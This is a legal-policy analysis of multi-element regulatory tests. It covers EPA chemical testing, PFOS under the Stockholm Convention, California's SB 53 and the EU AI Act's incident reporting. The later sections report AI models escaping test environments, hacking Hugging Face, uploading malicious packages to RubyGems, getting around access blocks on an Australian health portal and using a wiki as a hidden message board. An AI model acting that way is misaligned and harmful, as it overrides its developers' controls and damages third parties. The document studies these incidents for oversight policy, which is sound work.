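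The EPA often could not require tests of a chemical because, without those tests, it had too little evidence of risk. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised this arrangement for decades. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* explains that the EPA had to demonstrate certain risks before it could ask for information about them. Companies also did not have to test a new chemical before submitting it for review unless the EPA had issued a testing rule, and GAO found in 2005 that they generally did not test.

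The alternative based on quantity and exposure required no evidence that the chemical was toxic. But companies usually make little of a new chemical at first, so the EPA could use this alternative only after the chemical was widespread.

Suppose the EPA has enough early evidence to order tests for 5% of dangerous chemicals, and the tests identify 90% of those. The EPA would catch 4.5% of dangerous chemicals. Perfect tests would raise that only to 5%, while letting the EPA order tests without any early evidence would raise it to 90%. The early-evidence requirement causes almost all of the misses, so removing other elements would help very little.

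The official counts are as low as this reasoning suggests:

| GAO's report | What it counted |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Complete test data for six chemicals, out of more than 60,000 on the EPA's inventory |
| 1991 | Test results for 22 chemicals, of which the EPA had assessed 13 |
| 2006 | Compulsory testing of fewer than 200 chemicals, out of 62,000 on the market in 1979 |
| 2013 | Rules to ban or limit five chemicals or classes of chemicals |

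These figures don't show what share of the dangerous chemicals was detected, because nobody knows how many of the 62,000 are dangerous. If nearly all were harmless, 200 tests might have been enough, but the EPA had not checked and cleared the others. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) found that neither the EPA nor the committee advising it had produced a list of chemicals that did not need testing.

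### Asbestos and the reform of 2016

Even with test results, the EPA had to meet a second legal test before it could restrict a chemical. It had to show that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk and choose the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. In 1989, after ten years of work, it banned nearly all uses of asbestos, a mineral whose dust causes cancer. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban.

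Asbestos had one of the longest records of harm of any material, and the court accepted that it was dangerous. But the court objected that the EPA had compared a total ban only with doing nothing, and had not shown that milder measures would fail. It also faulted the agency for neglecting the dangers of substitutes, such as asbestos-free brakes that might not stop a car as well.

"Least burdensome" is a single element that can require several separate proofs. The Act listed seven kinds of restriction, and the court wanted the EPA to start with the mildest and work upwards. Suppose six options are milder than a ban, and the EPA has a 90% chance of proving each one inadequate, independently of the others. Its chance of proving all six inadequate is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Any superlative in a legal test can add to what must be proved in this way, since whoever has to prove that a measure is the mildest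 adequate one must rule out every milder one.

The court did allow the EPA to ban asbestos products that companies no longer made or had not yet invented. It accepted that the agency could not calculate the costs and benefits of unknown products, but concluded that the Act allowed a ban anyway. On this point the law treated new products more strictly than old ones, as Huber had found in many other American statutes.

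Congress amended the Act in 2016, partly because people had long worried that the EPA lacked the authority to obtain information and to regulate, according to Yen and Bowers (2021) in *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*. The EPA can now order tests to find out whether a chemical is risky, without first showing that it may be. The amendments removed the "least burdensome" requirement, and the EPA now judges whether a risk is unreasonable without considering costs. It must also reach a decision on each new chemical before a company may make it, which moves that part of the law towards a release test. To restrict an existing chemical, the EPA must still find that its risk is unreasonable. In March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that companies were still importing, 33 years after the agency lost in court.

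### Four criteria with alternatives inside them

The Stockholm Convention is a treaty that bans or restricts chemicals which last for years, build up in living things and travel around the world. A country proposes a chemical, and a committee of experts first screens it against the four criteria in the Stockholm Convention's *Information Requirements and Screening Criteria*. All four are necessary, as FAO's *Pesticide Registration Toolkit*, a guide from the UN's food and agriculture agency, makes plain by printing "AND" between them. But each criterion offers several alternatives. (Some laws on endangered species join the main criteria themselves with "or".)

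The screening of PFOS, a chemical that manufacturers used in firefighting foam, carpets and food packaging, shows the value of the alternatives. The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee's *Risk profile on perfluorooctane sulfonate* (2006) reports the results.

| Criterion | Evidence the treaty accepts | What PFOS had |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | A half-life above two months in water or six months in soil or sediment, or other evidence that it lasts | No breakdown in any environmental test, and a half-life in water above 41 years |
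| Accumulation | A concentration factor above 5,000 in aquatic species, other reasons for concern, or monitoring of wildlife | Factors of about 2,400 to 3,100 in fish, but very high levels in predators |
| Long-range transport | Worrying levels far from any source, monitoring that shows transport, or a model | High levels in Arctic animals |
| Harm | Evidence of harm, or toxicity data that show a potential for it | Deaths among monkeys and newborn rats in experiments |

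The concentration factor compares the amount of a chemical in a fish with the amount in the water around it. For PFOS, the factor was 2,796 in bluegill sunfish, 2,900 in trout liver and 3,100 in trout blood plasma, all well below the treaty's usual threshold. For chemicals without fish data, the treaty has a fallback threshold based on how much more readily a chemical dissolves in an oily liquid than in water. No one could measure this for PFOS, because it repels both.

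Both numbers suit chemicals that build up in fat, as most of the older pollutants do. PFOS instead binds to proteins in the blood and liver. The committee recognised that the fish number might not suit such a chemical, so it relied on wildlife studies. Polar bears in the Canadian Arctic had more PFOS in their livers than any other known chemical of its broad class, and over 160 times as much PFOS as the seals they eat. The committee admitted that comparing organs across species was uncertain, but the pattern held for mink, eagles and other predators.

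If the treaty had relied only on its numerical threshold, PFOS would have failed the whole test. More fish experiments would not have helped, because the problem was the threshold itself. Drafters tend to set thresholds based on hazards they already know, so it is wise to check whether a hazard that works differently could meet each one.

Evidence from the Arctic also met the transport criterion. PFOS hardly evaporates, and scientists were not sure how it reached the polar bears. One theory was that related chemicals evaporated, drifted north and turned into PFOS there. Nobody had to prove this, because the treaty accepts worrying levels far from any source as evidence of transport. A statute that required a proven mechanism would have delayed regulation. Because the same animals provided evidence for two of the four criteria, it was much less likely that one would be met without the other.

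### Whether a truly new chemical could pass

PFOS was more a neglected hazard than a new one. The monitoring data existed because the chemical had already spread around the world. Its largest maker, the American company 3M, produced an estimated 13,670 tonnes of the main ingredient between 1985 and 2002. Swedish researchers found PFOS in seabird eggs collected as early as 1968.

A similar chemical in its first year of production would not yet have been found in polar bears. Laboratory tests could still show persistence and toxicity, and a model could show that it would travel, but accumulation would be harder to establish. The treaty's phrase "other reasons for concern" covers high toxicity, so the same toxicity study could in principle satisfy the criteria for both accumulation and harm, depending on how broadly the committee read the phrase. The FAO toolkit leaves the criteria on transport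 and harm out of its automatic screening because they are partly subjective. Open wording lets a committee consider unfamiliar hazards, but companies can't easily predict how the committee will apply it.

After the screening, the committee had to decide whether PFOS was likely to do enough harm to justify global action. No one had found a polar bear that PFOS had made ill. Canadian officials compared the highest level in a bear's liver, 3.77 micrograms per gram, with the 40.8 micrograms at which rats' livers showed damage. The bear was well below that. But the officials divided the rat figure by 100, to allow for differences between species and individuals, between the laboratory and the wild, and between a harmful dose and a safe one:

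3.77 / (40.8 / 100) = 9.2

A result above 1 indicates a risk. Without the safety factor, which allows for what nobody had measured, the result would have been 0.09, so the factor alone raised it above 1. A drafter can do something similar by stating in advance what a decision-maker should assume when data are missing, which is close to setting a presumption.

Sweden proposed listing PFOS in July 2005, and it passed the screening that November. The committee adopted its assessment a year later, and the treaty's members listed the chemical in May 2009, restricting it rather than banning it outright. The version that the UK government (2024) published still permits some production. By the time of the listing, 3M had already solved most of the problem by ending its production of PFOS, which it announced in 2000 and completed by early 2003.

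### What caused the delays

The strongest evidence that the 1976 Act's structure held back testing comes from a voluntary scheme. GAO reported in 2006 that the EPA had asked companies to volunteer data on about 2,800 chemicals they made or imported in large quantities. Companies had agreed to provide data on roughly 2,500 of these, more than 12 times as many as the EPA had forced anyone to test since 1979. Laboratories could evidently have done far more testing than the law had led to. The comparison somewhat overstates the scheme's success, because companies are most likely to have data already on widely used chemicals.

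Other causes delayed the work too. According to GAO's 1990 report, members of the committee that recommended chemicals for testing often missed its meetings. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991) found that the EPA had not yet assessed 9 of the 22 chemicals for which it had test results. A requirement to prove risk before testing cannot explain that delay, because the EPA already had the results.

The 2016 reform is a rough test of what happens when Congress removes the worst obstacles. The EPA kept missing deadlines for both new and existing chemicals. Bergeson & Campbell's *GAO Report Finds Workforce Planning Gaps Contributed to EPA's Missed TSCA Deadlines* (2023) reports GAO's finding that poor workforce planning was partly to blame. An agency that can order more tests needs more people to read the results, so a drafter who removes an element should ask for the staff too.

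The cause is harder to identify for asbestos. The 1989 ban failed because of the "least burdensome" requirement and a demanding court, but the court left the EPA free to do the missing analysis and try again. Lack of money, lack of political support and fear of losing a second time may all have contributed to the delay over the next three decades, and we can't separate their effects. In environmental review, the rule on catastrophes ended because of politics and a dispute about legal authority, not because of how well or badly it detected them.

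None of these hazards failed the legal test mainly because several elements were each moderately uncertain. One requirement was usually the main obstacle: evidence of risk before testing, proof that no milder measure would work, or a direct link to the project. This counts against the claim that compounding loss is the usual problem, but doesn't refute it, because these cases are famous, and cases become famous when lawyers can fight over one clear obstacle. When an official closes a file because the evidence on every element looks middling, there is nothing for a court or an auditor to find.

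### Did the elements keep out weak cases?

Supporters of strict elements argue that these tests did what they should, and the argument is persuasive for the Stockholm criteria. A chemical that breaks down within a week, or never leaves the river where a factory spilled it, doesn't need a treaty even if it is very poisonous. The criteria define the problem the treaty exists to solve, so dropping one would bring in cases that national governments can handle better.

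For environmental review, the argument rests on the burden of false alarms. The railway's 3,600 pages are a vivid example, but the Supreme Court gave no count of the valuable projects that lawsuits had stopped or the harms that long statements had prevented. The Council's objection to worst-case analysis was better founded, because the method gave agencies no way to know when they had finished.

The argument is weakest for chemical testing. A requirement for early evidence keeps out weak cases only if it separates them from strong ones, and this one mostly separated chemicals that someone had studied from chemicals that no one had. A needless test wastes a company's money, but that is less harmful than a needless ban, which can destroy a useful product. By the formula for standards of proof given earlier, if missing a dangerous chemical is 99 times as bad as ordering a needless test, the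 EPA should order a test whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. The 1976 Act did require less evidence for a test than for a ban, but the EPA often could not meet even the "may present" standard for a chemical that nobody had studied.

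## Applying the analysis to California's AI incident reports

California's SB 53 requires AI developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two of the four require a death or injury, so a developer can't have evidence of either before someone is hurt. In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. State officials said this did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

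### What a developer has to report

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set out the definitions in an analysis of the bill that September. They combine as follows:

- The incident involves a *frontier model*, meaning one with broad training data AND general output AND a wide range of uses AND more than 10²⁶ computing operations in its training
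- AND at least one of these is true:
  - *Weights:* someone accesses, changes or takes the model's weights without permission AND this results in death or bodily injury
  - OR *Catastrophe:* harm occurs AND it results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
  - OR *Loss of control:* the developer loses control of the model AND this causes death or bodily injury
  - OR *Deception:* the model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring AND does so outside an evaluation designed to provoke this AND in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

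The catastrophe and deception branches depend on a second definition, which has its own layers. A *catastrophic risk* must satisfy all of these:

- The risk is foreseeable AND material
- AND the developer's work on the model, or its use or release, would materially contribute to the harm
- AND the harm would be over 50 people killed or seriously injured OR property damage above $1 billion
- AND the harm would come from a single incident
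- AND in that incident the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, OR evade the control of its developer or user, OR act without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- AND no exclusion applies

The exclusions cover information that is already public in much the same form, lawful federal activity, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count as property damage.

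The test requires a frontier model whichever kind of incident occurred. If a model is 90% likely to have passed the compute threshold, the chance that the whole test is met can't exceed 90%, however many kinds of incident the legislature adds. Engineers often estimate training operations as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 35 trillion fragments comes to 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations, just above the threshold. Often only the developer has these figures.

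The words "single incident" rule out adding together harms from separate incidents. If a model carried out 40 unconnected attacks that each did $30 million of damage, the total would be $1.2 billion, but no single attack would come close to the threshold. A regulator could argue that the attacks formed one campaign, and the dispute would then be about what "incident" means.

Emergencies have a shorter deadline. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that a developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. But this provision covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. If thieves took a model's weights and announced that they would use them in an attack, it would not require the developer to warn anyone until the theft had injured somebody, unless the theft also fitted another of the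 four kinds of critical safety incident.

### How actual harm became a requirement

The committee had approved an earlier version of SB 53 by 10 votes to none. Legislators amended the bill on 5 September 2025, six days before it returned to the committee for a hearing. In its analysis, the committee listed the changes and described them as addressing "opposition concerns". One change narrowed certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". These were presumably the categories covering model weights and loss of control, since both now require death or bodily injury.

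Other amendments in the same list removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, excluded models below the compute threshold, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The definition of a catastrophe, however, became broader in one respect. The committee's July analysis described it as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and by September the number of people had dropped to 50, which makes no difference for incidents in which nobody is hurt.

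The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic supported it.

There are serious arguments for requiring actual harm. Outsiders can check whether someone was injured, whereas "loss of control" could describe anything from an escaped model to a program that ignores an instruction to stop. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 tests a year and, in one of every 1,000, a model tries something it isn't permitted to do. If the developer had to report every attempt, it would file 100 reports a year, mostly about behaviour the tests were meant to find. A small state office could miss the important report among them. The developer might also test less to avoid filing reports. And a detailed account of how a model got past its controls could help an attacker if it leaked.

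These arguments justify some kind of filter, but requiring an injury is a poor one for this purpose. Whether an escaped model injures anyone depends partly on what it happens to reach. The same fault could expose a company's files or interfere with a hospital's equipment, and the state would hear about it only in the second case. The legislature could instead have required reports only when a model got outside the developer's systems, which would have excluded nearly all of the 100 attempts in the example.

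SB 53 also has separate protections against leaks. It exempts incident reports from California's public records law, as the text published by CounselStack shows, and requires the state to consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. The burden on the state office is a stronger objection, but nobody can tell how heavy it would be without knowing how often models escape.

### The Hugging Face incident under each branch

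In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI revealed the incident itself (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). No deaths or injuries are known. The table applies each branch to those facts.

| Branch | What the incident had | What it lacked or left in doubt | Main reason for failing |
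|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unauthorised access to another company's systems | Death or injury; access to a frontier model's weights | Scope exclusion |
| Catastrophe | A cyberattack by models outside their developer's control | Harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage | Scope exclusion, on the stricter reading |
| Loss of control | Models that escaped their test environment | Death or injury | Scope exclusion |
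| Deception | Models that got past their developer's controls | Deception; the purpose of the test; increased catastrophic risk | Uncertainty |

The loss-of-control branch describes the event best, since it is hard to argue that a developer still controls a model that has left its test environment and attacked another company. But this branch also excludes the event most clearly, because it requires a death or bodily injury, and even perfect logs from both companies would not show one. The weights branch excludes the event for the same reason, even if the models reached weights stored at Hugging Face.

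The catastrophe branch is harder to interpret. On the stricter reading, a catastrophic risk has materialised only when more than 50 people have died or been seriously injured, or property damage has passed $1 billion. The incident fell far short of that. On a looser reading, the risk materialises when the dangerous conduct takes place, and any resulting harm is enough. Hugging Face suffered harm, and an autonomous cyberattack is one of the listed kinds of conduct. The looser reading makes the word "harm" more significant, since the branch doesn't say how much harm there must be. The stricter reading fits the ordinary meaning better, because few people would say that a risk of 50 deaths had materialised when nobody died.

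A court or the legislature would have to decide which reading is right, because more evidence about the incident would not settle the question. The doubt about the nurse in the hospital example was different, because better records could have shown what happened.

The deception branch is the only one that doesn't require injury or completed harm, so it was the only realistic way for the incident to qualify. Four elements were in doubt.

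*Was each model a frontier model?* The newest large models from a leading developer were probably trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but a smaller model might not have been. A model still in training might also have a frontier developer without yet being a frontier model. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with enough computing power. The law still covers some unreleased models, because the reporting form has to record whether an incident involved internal use.

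*Did the models deceive OpenAI?* That depends on whether they hid what they were doing or misreported it, which an investigator could try to establish from the logs. Escaping is not enough by itself, since a prisoner who climbs a wall in plain view defeats the prison's controls without misleading anyone.

The statute makes an exception for tests designed to provoke "this behavior", and OpenAI could argue that it applies because the models were being tested. But "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer in order to defeat its controls. A test of whether a model can find security flaws isn't designed to provoke such deception, even if the model deceives the developer during the test. The exception makes sense for a staged deception that stays inside the test, but much less sense for an attack on a real company.

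The most difficult element is whether the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that can break into one company without human direction might break into a power company next, which suggests a greater danger. But access to one company's data doesn't show that a model could kill 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. If OpenAI already knew how capable the models were, it could also say that the incident demonstrated nothing new.

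"Material" or "materially" appears at three points along this path, each time without a number, so a decision-maker has little guidance. Suppose the incident persuades experts that the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster is 3 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. The risk has tripled, which sounds material, but the expected damage has risen by only $200,000 a year, which a large company might call trivial. The developer is the first to decide which comparison to use.

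### Whether scope or uncertainty did more

Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's lawyers had estimated a 90% chance that the frontier-model element was met, 70% for deception, 70% for the absence of a test designed to provoke it, and 55% for increased catastrophic risk. If the elements are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.55, or about 24%. Lawyers who applied a more-likely-than-not standard to each element separately would report the incident, but would not if they applied it to the whole branch.

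The elements are probably linked, because logs showing that a model covered its tracks would support both deception and increased risk. That link would raise the combined probability above 24%, but never above 55%, the probability of the least likely element. So even with generous assumptions, there is at least a 45% chance that an investigation that resolved every doubt would find OpenAI had no duty to report under this branch.

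Removing only the words "causing death or bodily injury" from the loss-of-control branch would make the incident qualify if either model was a frontier model, which the lawyers in this example think is 90% likely. This change would raise the incident's chance of qualifying far more than a perfect investigation could.

Scope exclusion therefore did more to keep the incident out, but it was not the only cause. SB 53 joins the four branches with "or", so the incident had to fail all of them to be excluded. A clear finding of deception and increased risk would have been enough to include it, even without an injury. The deception branch is a real example of compounding loss, but it mattered so much only because the simpler branches had already excluded any incident without a victim.

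*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The loss-of-control branch also excludes every one of these incidents that injured nobody.

SB 53's penalties do little to encourage a developer to report a doubtful case. Suppose a company thinks an incident is 24% likely to qualify, sees a 50% chance that the state will find out, and would pay the maximum penalty for staying silent. Its expected penalty is 0.24 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $120,000. Under the earlier maximum of $10 million, it would have been $1.2 million. A large frontier developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so fear of bad publicity or losing the state's trust probably matters more than either amount.

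The state has other ways to learn about such a failure. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents, and certain employees have legal protection if they reveal serious dangers. But a quarterly summary is a poor substitute for prompt notice of an attack, and the other two routes work only if an outsider or employee knows enough to recognise the danger.

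A wider definition would not help with incidents that developers fail to notice. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* refers to AI agents that hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. The 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a legislature that wants earlier reports also has to require monitoring.

### Proposals to change the definition

OpenAI had once opposed SB 53, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Constantin reports that OpenAI proposed covering conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

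That wording would cover the Hugging Face incident, which prompted the proposal, and the word "could" means that harm need not have occurred yet. But the wording still requires two elements, so it fits some more dangerous incidents less well. A model that shut down a water company's pumps without reading any private files might bypass security controls but compromise no confidential information. A model that sabotaged its own developer's safety research would not affect a third party.

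GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends a wider change, with mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and independent investigations of the serious ones. It points out that the public learned about the recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved. (OpenAI did notify the European authorities about the Hugging Face incident.) GovAI also wants developers to preserve specified data, which would help in applying the deception branch, whose doubtful elements depend on what the models did and why.

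Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the narrower law had been a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. On 18 September 2026 Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The recommendations were to include updating the definition of a critical safety incident to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, adds that the recommendations could be the basis for a special legislative session.

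The instruction addresses the branch that most clearly excluded the Hugging Face incident. Requiring the new definition to cover known incidents is a sensible minimum. But a definition that describes only escapes from test environments and attacks on outside companies would meet that requirement, and it could still miss a model that causes trouble in some other way. The Stockholm Convention's fish threshold had the same weakness, because it suited older pollutants but not PFOS.

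Meanwhile, Attorney General Rob Bonta began to seek information by other means, opening an investigation in September and later subpoenaing OpenAI for more details about the security of its models (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). An SB 53 report might not have answered the same questions, because it needs to include only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. But it would have reached the state within 15 days of the discovery.

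The agency's recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's announcement, they would expand incident reporting, set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing throughout a model's development and deployment. They would also let the state order a shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

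"Expanded" reporting could mean adding financial loss to death and injury, which would still exclude a model that escaped but did no damage before its developer caught it. It could also mean removing the harm element, which would include that model. The testing proposal could matter more than either change if developers had to pass the tests before releasing a model.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that lawmakers acted sooner, introducing bills on 7 December that included safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI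 Safety Bills* (2026) identifies Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 as the main bill on self-improvement, and describes other proposals that would make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control.

Criminal liability for the escape itself would apply even if nobody was hurt, but it would also give developers a strong reason to keep quiet about escapes or describe them as something else. GovAI instead proposes trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. A legislature that adopted the criminal penalties would have to decide whether a prompt report reduced them, or it might learn about fewer incidents than it does now.

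SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to advise each year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This review doesn't include "critical safety incident", so it could adjust the compute threshold every year and leave the injury requirement alone. The Office of Emergency Services must also start publishing anonymised annual figures on the incidents it has reviewed. A low number would be weak evidence of safety as long as most escapes fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident.

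The same drafting choice matters beyond California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws that include incident reporting, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, credits SB 53 with inspiring their frameworks. The Carnegie report describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks while policymakers are still unsure what to do. An injury requirement works against that purpose because it delays reports until someone has been hurt. In either state, a shorter deadline or a larger fine would not lead to a report of an escape that hurt nobody unless the law's definition of an incident covered it.

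## Applying the analysis to the EU AI Act and a developer's own criteria

The EU AI Act covers more kinds of harm than SB 53, and OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the European authorities under it. But the Act's definition of a serious incident is a poor fit for cyberattacks by models, and the Act may not apply to a model that is still in testing. Two other break-ins from 2026 raise these problems. The Act's ban on manipulation, its procedure for adding high-risk uses and OpenAI's rule for choosing which dangers to track each require several conditions to be met at once, and each can miss a new risk for a different reason.

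### "Any of" four harms

Article 55 of the Act applies to developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Under Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

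- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The list suits the products lawmakers had in mind when they began work on the Act, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a water supply, but it suits a hacking model less well. Suppose a model breaks into a company's servers and copies confidential files. Nobody is hurt, and the company restores its service within a day, so the disruption is not irreversible. If the files contain personal data, there may be a breach of EU data protection law. Whether property suffered serious harm depends on whether copied data counts as property and on how much the clean-up cost.

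The definition also refers to an AI system, while Article 55 regulates models. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* calls this a contradiction. It may matter little in practice, because a model that can browse the web and run programs is already part of a system. More importantly, the paper points out that lawmakers defined a serious incident as harm that has already happened, although most of the Act deals with possible harm.

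The Commission appears to read the duty more widely. Recital 115, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, calls for a report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", which includes events before release. The Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that the Commission accepts as a way to comply. Its reporting duties apply throughout a model's life, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code also gives developers five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, a category that Article 3(49) doesn't mention. The Commission tied its reporting form to the Code in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

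This reading has a weak legal basis. A recital can help a court interpret a duty but can't create one, and a developer that hasn't signed the Code could argue that it owes only what Article 3(49) requires. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains the same definition in detail, but only for high-risk systems, and the law firm Freshfields points out that the guidance doesn't cover Article 55.

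### Models that are still in testing

The duties in Article 55 fall on developers that place a model on the EU market. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before then. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. OpenAI did not intend its models to attack Hugging Face, so the exclusion probably still applies.

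*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the exemption puts such tests outside the Act's reach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The exemption usefully spares researchers paperwork on models that may never become products, but it makes sense only while a model in testing stays in the laboratory.

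An example shows how the two problems combine. Suppose a model attacks a company during a test, and the developer's lawyers are 95% sure that a system was involved and 60% sure that the Act covers the model. They put the chance of a rights breach at 20%, serious harm to property at 30%, irreversible disruption of infrastructure at 2% and serious harm to health at 1%. If these four outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one is 46%, and the chance that the whole legal test is met is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.46, or 26%. The table shows the effect of two possible amendments, assuming the lawyers are 95% sure that the event would count as a cyberattack.

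| Amendment | Chance that the attack is reportable |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Cover models in testing | 43% |
| Add cyberattacks to the list of harms | 55% |
| Both | 92% |

Either amendment alone leaves a large gap. Without either amendment, a lawyer who considers the four harms one at a time would find each unlikely and advise against reporting, regardless of the answer about testing.

The 60% in this example expresses uncertainty about the law, rather than a detection rate over many cases. If a court decided that the exemption covers tests, the exemption would exclude every attack of this kind, not just 40% of them.

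### RubyGems and the Australian health portal

RubyGems is a public registry of software packages for the programming language Ruby. On 11 May 2026, AI agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to it, according to *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026). The three researchers believe the agents were OpenAI's. They found that the agents had tried to steal users' access keys, but could not tell whether any theft succeeded. The registry's maintainers had to suspend new registrations, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

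OpenAI accepts that its agents used the registry, but describes their tasks as harmless and says it could not confirm that they tried to exploit security flaws. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly.

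The second attack is better documented. On 18 June an OpenAI research team used an internal model to look up public spending on medicine. An Australian government portal for health statistics repeatedly blocked the model, but it found a way around the block. It read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). Compton (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* that the government found no sign that the model had reached personal information, and that OpenAI's own review found no evidence of access to patient records.

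| Element | RubyGems | Australian portal |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system caused the incident | Partly disputed | Accepted by OpenAI |
| Harm to life or health | None known | None known |
| Irreversible disruption of infrastructure | Only a suspension of registrations | None known |
| Breach of EU rights law | Possible if the agents stole keys | Unlikely |
| Serious harm to property | Some clean-up costs | Unclear, probably small |
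| A model the Act covers | Doubtful | Doubtful |

RubyGems looks like a case of compounding loss. Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure what the agents were trying to do, whether they stole anything or whether the Act covered them. Kitts and her colleagues had only the packages the agents left in public to work from. OpenAI's logs might answer the first two questions together, so a duty to preserve logs and show them to the regulator would help more here than a lower standard of proof for each element.

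The Australian case is closer to a scope exclusion. The main facts are agreed, and none of them fits the list of harms well. It is also unclear whether the testing exemption would apply, because the team was using a model to study medicine spending rather than studying the model itself. But if OpenAI had never offered that model in the EU, Article 55 might not cover it anyway.

The warning also came late. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach only in August, while reviewing its models' misbehaviour. The company notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by writing to a public mailbox.

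Developers may sometimes report more than the law requires. In a third incident, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German wiki as a message board. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the incident fits none of the four harms, but says OpenAI reported it anyway. Ten days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it. Whichever account is right, the Code makes voluntary reports easier by stating that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis also notes that the Code tells developers to consider near misses when they review their risks, although the Act never mentions near misses.

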